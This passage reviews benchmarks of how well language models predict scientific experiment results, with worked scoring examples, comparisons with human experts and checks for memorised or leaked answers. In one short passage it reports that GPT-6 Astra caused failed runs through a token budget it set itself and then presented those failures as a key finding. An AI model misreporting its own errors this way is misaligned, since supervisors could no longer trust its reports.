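Sehwag and colleagues then repeated the test with extra background knowledge. In one version, the model received facts that the question writers had selected, mostly from earlier studies. In another, the model wrote its own background before answering. The table shows some of the results.

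| Test-taker | No background | Experts' background | Model's own background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3% | 27.3% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 26.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 19.0% |
| Human experts | 20.2% | 21.0% | – |
| o3-mini | 19.8% | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0% | 22.9% | 20.6% |

The experts' background information helped every model, by about three percentage points on average. It helped the human experts less, raising their total from 82 correct answers to 85. They saw it only after answering the question once, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers.

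The models could already recall more than 70% of the background facts. Even so, nearly all of them did worse when Sehwag and colleagues removed the facts each model could recall. The researchers suggest that restating a fact draws attention to it and helps the model apply it to the experiment.

A less flattering explanation is that the choice of background may have hinted at the answers, because the question writers already knew the results. For the capuchin question, the background included the facts that brown capuchins and their close relatives use tools and tolerate others nearby while foraging, and that white-faced capuchins are less known for using tools. A model could recall all these facts and still fail to identify them as the relevant ones. To measure how much the choice of background helps, testers could ask specialists who haven't seen the results to write it.

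Having models write their own background before predicting appears to be an unreliable way to improve accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that it usually lowers accuracy, but it did so for just over half of the models, and some of the changes were tiny (one percentage point is about four questions). Among the larger changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini lost more than three points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than three.

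Another language model looked for the causes of the wrong answers. It found flawed reasoning in 87% of them and factual errors in 80%, but signs that the model being tested had misunderstood the task in only 10%. The low figure for misunderstanding suggests that the questions were clear. The high figures are harder to interpret, because a sound argument can lead to a wrong prediction when an experiment turns out unexpectedly, and a marker looking for faults in a failed prediction will probably find some.

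### Knowing which predictions to trust

A model that is right a quarter of the time could still be useful if it could identify which of its predictions were right. Sehwag and colleagues therefore asked the models and the experts to rate each question from 1 to 5 for confidence, difficulty and feasibility. The feasibility rating measures how easily someone could predict the result without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (easy).

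The experts' feasibility ratings predicted their accuracy well. They got about 5% of the questions right when they gave a rating of 1, and about 80% when they gave a 5. They can have given a 5 to at most about a quarter of the questions, since they got only 20% right overall.

The models scored around 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave. Some used little of the rating scale. Qwen 3 235B gave an average rating of 4.6, compared with the experts' 2.9, although it got fewer questions right than they did.

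The models did better on the questions that the experts considered predictable. They evidently had some of the relevant knowledge, but their own ratings didn't indicate when it was enough to predict the result. A laboratory could have a specialist pick out the most predictable questions and use the model's predictions only for those. The benefit might be small, because the specialist can already answer those questions.

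"Flat" is a slight exaggeration for some models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave questions that asked for a number an average feasibility rating of 2.0 and got 14% of them right. It gave multiple-choice questions an average rating of 3.2 and got 34% right. Its ratings therefore contained some information, at least about which type of question was harder.

On BrainBench, by contrast, accuracy rose with confidence for every model. Both results can be right, because the benchmarks measure confidence differently. Luo and colleagues inferred it from perplexities, while in SciPredict the model writes a numerical rating after its answer, and that rating may not match the model's underlying probabilities.

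The tasks also differ, because most SciPredict questions require the model to produce the result itself. Testers could separate the two explanations by running open models on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions and measuring confidence both ways for the same answers.

### Putting experiments in order

A good ranking is enough for a chemist to choose which of a dozen reactions to try first, even without the exact yield of each. Science Prediction Universe is a benchmark from Tu and colleagues with 100 public tasks and 16 private ones. In it, models produce a ranking and get far more help than they do in SciPredict.

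The test is for agents, which are models that can carry out many steps using software tools. Each agent has up to eight hours on a computer with a graphics processor. It can search the literature, install scientific software and run simulations, but must not look up the results. In one task, the agent ranks the yields of 13 copper-catalysed reactions that differ only in one additive. GPT-6 Astra spent 6.6 hours on this task and revised its ranking twice.

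A task has between 4 and 362 experiments, with a median of 16. The score is the Spearman correlation between the agent's ranking and the measured one, which, when there are no ties, is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of experiments and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of experiment i. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an exactly reversed one scores −1. Random rankings score 0 on average.

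Suppose an agent ranks four strains of the tomato fungus by root weight, from lightest to heaviest, and puts the middle two in the wrong order.

| Strain | Measured rank | Agent's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the score is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15), or 0.8. Chance alone could produce a score this high, because there are only 24 ways to order four strains. One of them is correct, and three others differ from it by a single swap between neighbours. An agent that picked an order at random would therefore score at least 0.8 in 4 cases out of 24, or 17% of the time.

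Tu and colleagues deal with this by calculating a chance threshold for each task, which is the score that only the top 5% of 4,000 random rankings exceed. For the four strains, the threshold would be 0.8, and only a perfect ranking would beat it. Larger tasks have lower thresholds because a random ranking of many items is unlikely to be even roughly right. The median threshold for the public tasks is 0.44, while the threshold for ranking 110 tomato genotypes by how much the plants branch is 0.18.

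Many tasks contain several groups of experiments, such as the same set of antibodies measured in two ways. The agent ranks the experiments within each group, and the task score is a weighted average of the group scores.

### Results on published experiments

Tu and colleagues tested 12 models in 13 configurations, because they ran GPT-6 Astra at both medium and maximum effort. The table shows the seven best configurations on the public tasks and the worst.

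| Configuration | Tasks scored | Task-adjusted mean | Tasks above chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.393 | 47% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 100 | 0.315 | 37% |
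| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 36% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have scores for fewer tasks, mainly because safety filters stopped them on the others. A plain average would favour a model that completed the easier tasks. The task-adjusted mean treats each score as the sum of how easy the task is and how good the configuration is, and uses these to estimate each configuration's average over all 100 tasks.

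Random rankings would beat the threshold on about 5% of tasks, so every configuration did much better than chance. But even the best configurations failed to beat the threshold on nearly half of their tasks. When comparing two experiments from the same group, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked them in the right order 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings.

The gap between the top six and the other seven appears to be real, though the evidence is weaker for Claude Fable 5.1, which completed only 30 tasks. The order within the top six is uncertain because scores vary from run to run, and Tu and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between any two of the six.

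The specialists avoided series in which the result rises or falls steadily with one condition, because an agent could score well by extending the trend. They then chose the final 100 tasks from a larger pool, partly by difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot test. The average score on these tasks could be lower than it would be for ordinary experiments if they mostly dropped tasks that were easy for GPT-6 Astra, or higher if they mostly dropped tasks that were impossible for it.

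The selection of tasks could also affect comparisons between models. Pilot scores depend partly on luck, so if the builders dropped tasks on which GPT-6 Astra happened to do well, its scores on the remaining ones would be unfairly low compared with Claude Opus 5.5's. This is another reason to give little weight to Claude's lead of 0.047.

### Results on unpublished experiments

Nobody used model scores to choose the private tasks, which cover unpublished experiments. Twelve of the 13 configurations ranked these experiments better than chance. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, had scores for only two tasks. Among the 11 configurations with at least 11 scored tasks, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41.

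GPT-6 Astra did worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, scoring 0.30 at medium effort and 0.32 at maximum. One might expect the opposite if the selection of the public tasks had put it at a disadvantage. But each average comes from 12 tasks and is very uncertain, and the private tasks cover different kinds of experiment.

The most striking difference is between two tasks about battery electrolytes. The laboratory dissolved the same lithium salt in various solvents, one at a time. It then measured each solution's ionic conductivity (how easily charged particles carry a current through the liquid) and electrochemical window (the range of voltages the liquid can withstand before it starts to react).

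All 13 configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on conductivity. A random ranking of the ten solutions would almost never do that well. On the electrochemical window, with eight solutions, the 12 configurations that submitted a ranking scored between −0.55 and 0.07. The agents had the same kind of information about the solvents in both tasks, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. Conductivity probably depends more on well-documented properties of the solvent, such as viscosity. The measured window depends on when a reaction produces enough current to count as having started.

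The average score on the window task was −0.35, which suggests but doesn't prove that the agents shared a wrong idea about what makes an electrolyte stable. About one in five random rankings of eight items would score that low, and if the agents all reasoned alike, their 12 scores provide little more evidence than one would.

Results for antibodies were also mixed. The agents ranked variants of one antibody fairly well by how strongly they bound at different acidities, with an average of 0.64. In another series, the laboratory changed single amino acids in a small antibody. On average, the agents ranked these variants no better than chance, both by binding and by how much protein the cells produced.

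### Why more work did not help

GPT-6 Astra ran nearly five times as long on a typical task at maximum effort as at medium effort, and the average cost per task rose from about $10 to $66. Its average score was 0.022 lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra effort is unlikely to have raised the average score by more than about 0.03.

At maximum effort, the agent usually had a complete ranking about a quarter of the way through its run. That first ranking was as good as the one it submitted. In 317 runs across all configurations, the agent changed a complete ranking before submitting it, and the average change in score was 0.001.

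An agent's choice of calculation seems to have mattered more than how long it ran. In one task, all 13 configurations ran quantum-chemistry calculations for between 4.7 and 8 hours to rank eight molecules by how efficiently they fluoresce. A molecule that has absorbed light can lose the energy by emitting light or in other ways. Five agents ranked the molecules by the competing ways of losing energy and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by the strength of the light-emitting step and scored between −0.50 and 0.17.

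A model can do well in a short run if it starts with the right approach. In one task, models had to rank 11 cell lines by how common they would be in a mixed culture after drug treatment. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took less than 15 minutes and had the best score, 0.81. It looked up which cell lines had the mutation that each drug targets and ranked those lines lowest.

Long calculations sometimes help too. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 7.4 hours modelling a strain sensor at four temperatures and scored 0.98. After its first draft, it swapped the order of 27 pairs, and 26 of the swaps were improvements. Tu and colleagues picked out these individual cases because the methods were distinctive, so the cases illustrate the explanation but can't establish how often it holds.

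The agents also estimated the quality of their own rankings poorly, as the models did in SciPredict. In total, 63 reports included the Spearman correlation the agent expected. The median expected correlation was 0.61, and the median result was 0.49. The expected correlations were almost no help in telling good rankings from bad ones, since their correlation with the actual scores was only 0.13.

### When models agree with one another

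A scientist might ask several models for a prediction and trust the answer if they agree. Tu and colleagues tested this approach by calculating the Spearman correlation between the rankings of different configurations. It averaged 0.52, while the correlation between the rankings and the measurements averaged 0.33. The configurations agreed with one another more than with the measurements on 81 of the 100 public tasks.

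Measurement error accounts for some of the difference, because two excellent forecasters would agree with each other more than with a noisy experiment. Shared assumptions also contribute. When experiments differed in a numerical condition such as temperature or concentration, a quarter of the submitted rankings were almost perfectly in ascending or descending order of that condition, compared with 11% of the measured rankings.

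On the strain sensor task, ten of the 13 configurations submitted rankings that rose or fell steadily with temperature. The measured resistance had almost no such trend, and all ten scored either 0.22 or −0.22. Assuming a steady trend could still be a reasonable first guess in ordinary laboratory work, because the benchmark excludes experiments with such trends by design.

The agents still tended to score higher on tasks where they agreed more, with a correlation of 0.56. Ranking the experiments by their average position across all the configurations scored 0.08 higher than the average submission. Averaging removes mistakes that differ between models but leaves the ones they share. On one cancer task, the rankings from 11 configurations had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another but only 0.27 with the measurements.

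### How predictable the experiments are

Chance variation in experimental results limits how well any forecaster can predict them, so a low score may be due to the experiment rather than the model. One way to estimate this limit is to repeat an experiment and use the first results to predict the second.

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biotechnology company Genentech, tests whether language models can predict the results of CRISPR screens. In these experiments, researchers use gene editing to alter thousands of genes and see which ones affect the cells. A screen might look for genes that help leukaemia cells survive a drug. The benchmark has 1,920 entries built from CRISPR screens, and for each one the model ranks the 100 genes most likely to have an effect.

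Relevant genes near the top of the list earn more credit. A gene in first place counts in full, one in third place counts half and one in seventh place counts a third. Dividing the total by the total for an ideal list gives a raw score. Some screens are easier than others to get right by luck, so De Brouwer and colleagues adjust for the average raw score of random lists:

adjusted score = (raw score − random score) / (1 − random score)

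A random list scores about 0 and an ideal one scores 1. On the main test set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.157, GPT-5.4 scored 0.147, and a combination of several models scored 0.163. Many of these screens are old enough for their results to be in the models' training data, so recall may have raised the scores.

A simple rule that uses no language model scored 0.133 by listing the genes that mattered most often in earlier screens of the same general type. It works because cells need some genes to grow under almost any conditions, so those genes turn up in many screens. Gemini 3 Pro scored only slightly higher, which suggests that the model adds only a little knowledge about the particular experiment.

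De Brouwer and colleagues then looked at 32 screens that appeared to repeat one another. The top genes from one screen, used as a prediction for its repeat, scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro's predictions. On those screens, the model scored about halfway between a random list and a repeat of the experiment, which is much better than a reader might assume from a score of 0.157 out of 1.

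Tu and colleagues could estimate the best possible performance on their private tasks because the laboratories measured those experiments more than once. SciPredict and Science Prediction Universe have no such estimate, so an accuracy of 25% or a correlation of 0.478 could be far below what is possible or fairly close to it.

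## Comparing model predictions with those of human experts

When nobody knows how predictable an experiment is, researchers can compare a model's score with that of human experts, who face the same chance variation. Getting 25% of questions right seems poor for a model until it is compared with specialists who get 20%. But the expert score depends on whom the researchers recruit, what they let the experts do and how they combine the answers.

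### Conditions for a fair comparison

An expert has to know the subject of the question, not just the wider field. A botanist who studies pollination may know little more than a keen gardener about fungi in salty soil, so a model that beats that botanist on the tomato question has not achieved much. To address this, SciPredict gave specialists questions close to their own fields, while BrainBench asked people to rate their expertise on each item.

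The comparison also depends on the experts' time and tools. A scientist planning a real experiment might spend days reading earlier studies. An expert given a few minutes and no access to those studies is working under much worse conditions, while the model was trained on much of the literature. If the experts can search the web, the researchers also have to stop them from asking a chatbot, or the experts' predictions may partly come from a language model.

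Experts also need a reason to answer carefully, such as a bonus for accuracy. If they earn only a fixed fee for finishing a survey, they can click through it and be paid the same.

About five people judged each BrainBench item. With hundreds of items, that is enough to estimate how often a typical expert is right, but five answers are too few to estimate reliably how a large panel would have answered any one item.

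### One expert, the average or the best

Suppose five botanists and a model forecast how much heavier the treated tomato roots will be at moderate salt. The correct answer is 18%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Botanist A | 4% | 14 |
| Botanist B | 10% | 8 |
| Botanist C | 15% | 3 |
| Botanist D | 26% | 8 |
| Botanist E | 40% | 22 |
| Model | 23% | 5 |
| Average of the five botanists' forecasts | 19% | 1 |

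The model beats four of the five botanists, and its error is less than half of their average error of 11 points. But the average of their forecasts easily beats the model, because three botanists guessed too low, two guessed too high, and their errors nearly cancel. Botanist C also beats the model, although nobody could have known before the experiment that C would be the most accurate. Whether the model outperformed the experts therefore depends on whether we compare it with a typical botanist or with their average forecast.

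Pooling experts' answers can also improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If five experts are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. A model that is right 64% of the time is more accurate than each expert but less accurate than the vote. If each expert is right only 45% of the time, pooling lowers accuracy to 41%. And if the same earlier study has misled all the experts, their errors don't cancel at all.

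*TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how people rate foods, compared models with individual tasters on how often they put two products in the same order as the average of the other tasters' ratings. The median taster scored 65.0% and the best model 66.1%. On a wider set of product pairs, that model scored 68.3%, which is about as good as the average of two tasters' ratings, so a small panel would do better than the model.

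### GPT-4 and 119 researchers

Lippert and colleagues used a behavioural experiment on reactions to anger at work for which 119 researchers, who had an incentive to be accurate, had forecast the results. They asked GPT-4 for its forecasts 50 times and averaged them to compare with the researchers' average. The averaged forecasts correlated with the 24 measured effects at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the researchers.

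The table also includes results for single forecasts and for two groups of university students from a later study. Squared error measures how far the forecasts were from the actual effects, so lower is better.

| Forecasters | Correlation, median individual | Correlation, pooled | Squared error, median individual | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
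| GPT-4, 50 runs | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, 43 runs | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Students, group 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Students, group 2 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

A single run of GPT-4 had a clearly higher correlation than a typical researcher, but pooling predictions helped the researchers more and almost closed the gap. The researchers' pool had a slightly lower squared error than GPT-4's. The best individual researcher had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4's best run. With only 24 effects, the small differences between the two pools don't show that either was better.

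Forecasts can correlate highly with the real effects and still be inaccurate, as the students' results show. One group's pooled forecasts had the highest correlation in the table, 0.92, but their squared error was more than four times that of GPT-4's. Correlation measures how consistently forecasts rise and fall with the real effects but not how close they are in size, so someone who predicted every effect to be exactly three times its real size would get a correlation of 1.

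The 24 effects also covered only six traits, such as warmth and competence, for each pairing of a man or woman expressing anger with a man or woman judging them. Gender mattered little, so most of the variation was between the six traits. A forecaster could score well by knowing roughly how anger affects each trait, even while expecting too much gender bias, as the researchers did.

Lippert and colleagues knew the results when they wrote the prompt for GPT-4. They committed to a single prompt to limit any influence this knowledge might have, and they recommend that future tests collect predictions before the experiment.

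### Choosing the better of two research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with human experts, who predicted results less accurately. Each question describes two methods from AI research, such as two ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The answers come from conference papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1.

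The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and added a program that finds and summarises related papers. This system got 77% of the test pairs right. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Each model saw every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25% instead of 50%.

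For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic. About two thirds of them had published on their topic. The 25 experts spent an average of nine minutes on each answer and received $50 for completing their set.

| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' system | 29 | 64.4% |
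| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |

The experts' majority vote did slightly worse than chance. Wen and colleagues treat the best expert on each topic as a ceiling for human performance, but they chose those experts by their scores on the same questions, so luck inflates the result. Each topic had nine pairs on average. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the top scorer would get 69% right on average. The best experts' score of 60% is therefore no evidence that they could predict these results.

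The experts agreed with the majority on 75.1% of their answers, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between reviewers at a major AI conference. This is weak evidence that the experts share a view of what works, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people answering by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

These pairs seem to have been hard for the system as well as the experts, since the system scored 13 points lower on them than on the full test. Complicated mathematics may explain some of the experts' errors. When the idea with more complicated mathematics was the worse one, it often misled the experts but not the system.

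With only forty-five pairs, a lead of seven could shrink a lot if the test were repeated. The system had also practised on thousands of questions in exactly this format, with the answers, whereas the experts relied on their years of research experience. Letting experts practise on a few hundred old pairs would show how much of the lead comes from this practice.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 ideas, some of them AI-generated, from another study whose researchers had run the experiments but never released the projects. The system's accuracy was 63.6%, which is good evidence that it can predict results it could not have seen, though this is again well below 77%.

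A follow-up suggests that this kind of training works for much smaller models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards to test whether models could predict which idea in a pair did better on a particular benchmark. After training, a model with 8 billion weights got 77.1% right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. A version that explained its reasoning before answering got 71.4%.

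The main test and training sets in the follow-up contain ideas from the same years, so a model may already have been trained on some of the results. Mule and colleagues therefore also used pairs from 2024 onwards in other fields, as well as Wen and colleagues' test pairs, and report that the skill carried over. Their main comparison, with GPT-5, shows that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of expert, though it doesn't help to settle how good the experts are. Someone who tested only off-the-shelf models in 2025 would have concluded that neither models nor experts could do the task.

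### The best attempt at choosing experiments

Researchers usually forecast results to decide which experiment to run next, and someone who can foresee a failure can skip that experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill with eight AI research problems, including some on selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The details are secret so that models can't learn solutions in training. The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The budget is 40 hours on one graphics processor.

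The human experts worked under unusually good conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the literature beforehand. The experts had the same budget and the same model to write their code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

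The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much processor time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals extend well below 1, so they may be no better than the experts.

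The final results were much closer. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each researcher's final solution on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert's gets 1, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. Both figures can be right because progress usually slows towards the end of a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Calling the model "more than twice as good as an expert" would therefore be a poor description, since its final result was 14% better.

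Comparing the best expert on each task with a model's average over six runs favours the humans. But each task had three experts on average, so the best of them may not be outstanding. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

The test probably also favours the models because every task has a quick, clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks and gave them to an older model, Claude Opus 5.0. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so nobody knows how much their results would have worsened.

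The experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at distinguishing real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly. They took 1,173 experiments from these runs and asked models to forecast each score, given the earlier experiments in the run and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. Repeating some of the experiments showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. This part of the study compares models only with simple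 rules, so it remains unknown whether experts are better or worse than models at pure forecasting.

TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, and choosing a problem may be harder than solving it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) used the published work of one leading political scientist as its standard. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to propose better questions.

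### A professional standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models' work was good enough for it to use. The test consisted of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, with a rubric based on what Epoch expects of employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be willing to automate the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round.

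In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor would have to catch that mistake before any of the work was usable. If an employee had submitted the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

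Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

These results don't conflict with TasteVal's, because a model can choose experiments more efficiently than an expert and still write a report that an employer would send back. Epoch also judges models against a rubric for acceptable work rather than a human score, and employees' first drafts may often fall short of that rubric too. Failure on every remaining task is also less surprising because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. For example, it removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

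### Combining human and model predictions

The obvious way for a laboratory to use both its experts and a model is to let people consult the model. Lippert and colleagues tried this with one group of students, who revised their forecasts after using a chatbot powered by GPT-4. The students' median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23. A typical run of GPT-4 alone had an error of 0.09, so most of the students would have done better to copy the model's forecasts.

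*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* leaves the combining to a formula. It uses the 100 BrainBench items that GPT-4 wrote, the experts' 503 answers to them and three Llama 2 models. For a team of one human and one model, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b_H x_H + b_M x_M)])

Here p is the probability that the first of the two abstracts is the real one. The human's input, x_H, is their confidence rating, positive if they chose the first abstract and negative if they chose the second. The model's input, x_M, is the difference in perplexity between the abstracts, with its sign set the same way. The weights b_H and b_M reflect how much each teammate's confident answers should count, and b₀ corrects for any overall bias towards one option. This is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no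 outcome. To test it on an item, the researchers fit the weights using only the other 99.

Suppose b₀ is 0, b_H is 1 and b_M is 8. An expert chooses the first tomato abstract with a confidence of 0.9, but the model's perplexity is 0.05 lower for the second. The sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so p is 62% and the team goes with the expert. If the perplexity difference were 0.30, the sum would be 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5, so p would be 18% and the team would go with the model.

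The method requires teammates to be calibrated, in the loose sense that each is right more often when more confident. Otherwise, the formula would sometimes favor a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. The teammates must also make different mistakes, since a partner who is wrong on the same items can't correct anything. Both conditions hold on BrainBench, where people and models are each more accurate when more confident, and the items that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models.

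Adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models, even though the humans were less accurate than the models on their own. Adding a human to a single model also helped more than adding a second model. The paper's significance tests show that the gain was consistent across teams, but they don't measure how many more items a laboratory could expect to get right.

When the researchers removed the confidence ratings and kept only the choices, teams with a human were no longer reliably better. For a team of two, this is because the teammate with the larger weight then wins every disagreement, so the other has no effect on the team's choices.

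The researchers deliberately chose favourable conditions. They used GPT-4's items because the models' lead over people was smaller there, and avoided the best-performing models because a human can add little to a far superior model. Today's models may have a larger lead on some tasks. They may also fail the calibration condition, as they did on SciPredict, where their own ratings hardly indicated which predictions were right. The experts' ratings did indicate this, so a fitted formula could still use them to give the human's prediction more weight when it was more likely to be right.

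## Checking for memorised and leaked answers

A model's lead over human experts on a prediction test means little if the model has already seen the results. The paper may be in its training data, or the researchers may have described the work earlier in a preprint or a talk. A model with web access may find the result in a search. The wording of a question can also reveal the answer.

*Contamination* means that test questions, answers or source papers are in a model's training data. *Temporal leakage* is broader and covers any information from after the supposed date of the prediction, whether it reaches the model through training, a search or the question itself. Each route needs a different check, and every check can miss some leaks.

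| How the result reaches the model | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is in the training data | Use only papers from after the training cutoff, or look for signs of memorisation | Training data newer than the declared cutoff; papers the model saw only once or twice |
| An earlier preprint or talk is in the training data | Date each result by its first public trace | Traces that the tester doesn't find |
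| A search turns up the result | Switch off search, limit it by date or record it | With a date limit, pages that someone edited later |
| The question hints at the result | Write it from material that predates the result | Hints in the choice of question |

### BrainBench's memory checks

Luo and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the BrainBench abstracts. One check compares a text's perplexity with how far zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, can shrink it:

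ratio = ZLIB(X) / PPL(X)

Here ZLIB(X) is the compressed size of the text X, and PPL(X) is its perplexity. Only the perplexity depends on the model's training. If a text is hard to compress but has low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. Suppose two passages both compress to 900 bytes, and a model's perplexity is 9 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The ratios ZLIB(X)/PPL(X) are 100 and 600, so the model is more likely to have memorised the second passage.

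For comparison, Luo and colleagues used the Gettysburg Address, which is written in old-fashioned English and probably appears many times in any large collection of web text. The speech showed signs of memorisation in the three largest models, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Luo and colleagues also calculated the ratio for papers they knew were in or out of the training data, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Galactica's training data, for example, included biology preprints from the second half of 2021 but none from 2023. The ratio therefore can't show whether BrainBench was in the training data. It mainly shows that the models had not seen the abstracts as often as they would have seen a famous speech.

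Luo and colleagues suspect that the groups overlap because models keep only general patterns from most papers. Alternatively, the ratio may be too insensitive to detect slight memorisation. A fall in perplexity from 8.08 to 8.00 changes the ratio by only 1%, but a gap that small can determine a model's answer to a BrainBench item.

Other tests for whether a text was in the training data have similar problems. Zhang and Stadie (2026) note in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that such tests do little better than chance at the scale of pre-training. They also reanalysed a study of two otherwise identical models, one of which had benchmark documents in its pre-training data. A single copy of a document raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. One exposure to a BrainBench abstract would therefore probably have little effect, but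 a model may see the same abstract several times, because it may appear on the journal's website, in PubMed and in other databases.

Publication dates are better evidence. The BrainBench papers came out in 2023, and most of the models had training cutoffs in 2022, so the main worry is that preprints were in the training data. Luo and colleagues reasoned that if preprints were helping, papers from early 2023 would be easier for the models, because those were more likely to have had a preprint before the cutoff. They found no such pattern. For the three largest models, the correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03.

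With 200 abstracts, this check could easily miss a weak correlation. It also works only if papers published in October were much less likely than those published in January to have a preprint from before the cutoff. Journals can take a year to publish a paper, so many of the October papers may have had 2022 preprints too. A more direct check would be to compare the models' accuracy on papers with and without a preprint from before the cutoff.

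The most convincing check is to train a model without the test material. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on data that left out preprints and the BrainBench items. The largest of these models still beat the experts, so a model can beat them without having seen the papers. The 15 main models scored, on average, about nine points higher than the largest GPT-2 model, and this check doesn't show whether that difference came from size, better training or leaked results.

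### Whether a date filter is enough

Sehwag and colleagues say that SciPredict's starting date of 31 March 2025 prevents leakage from the models' training data. They dated each paper by when its first version went online, so they would exclude a paper with a preprint from February 2025.

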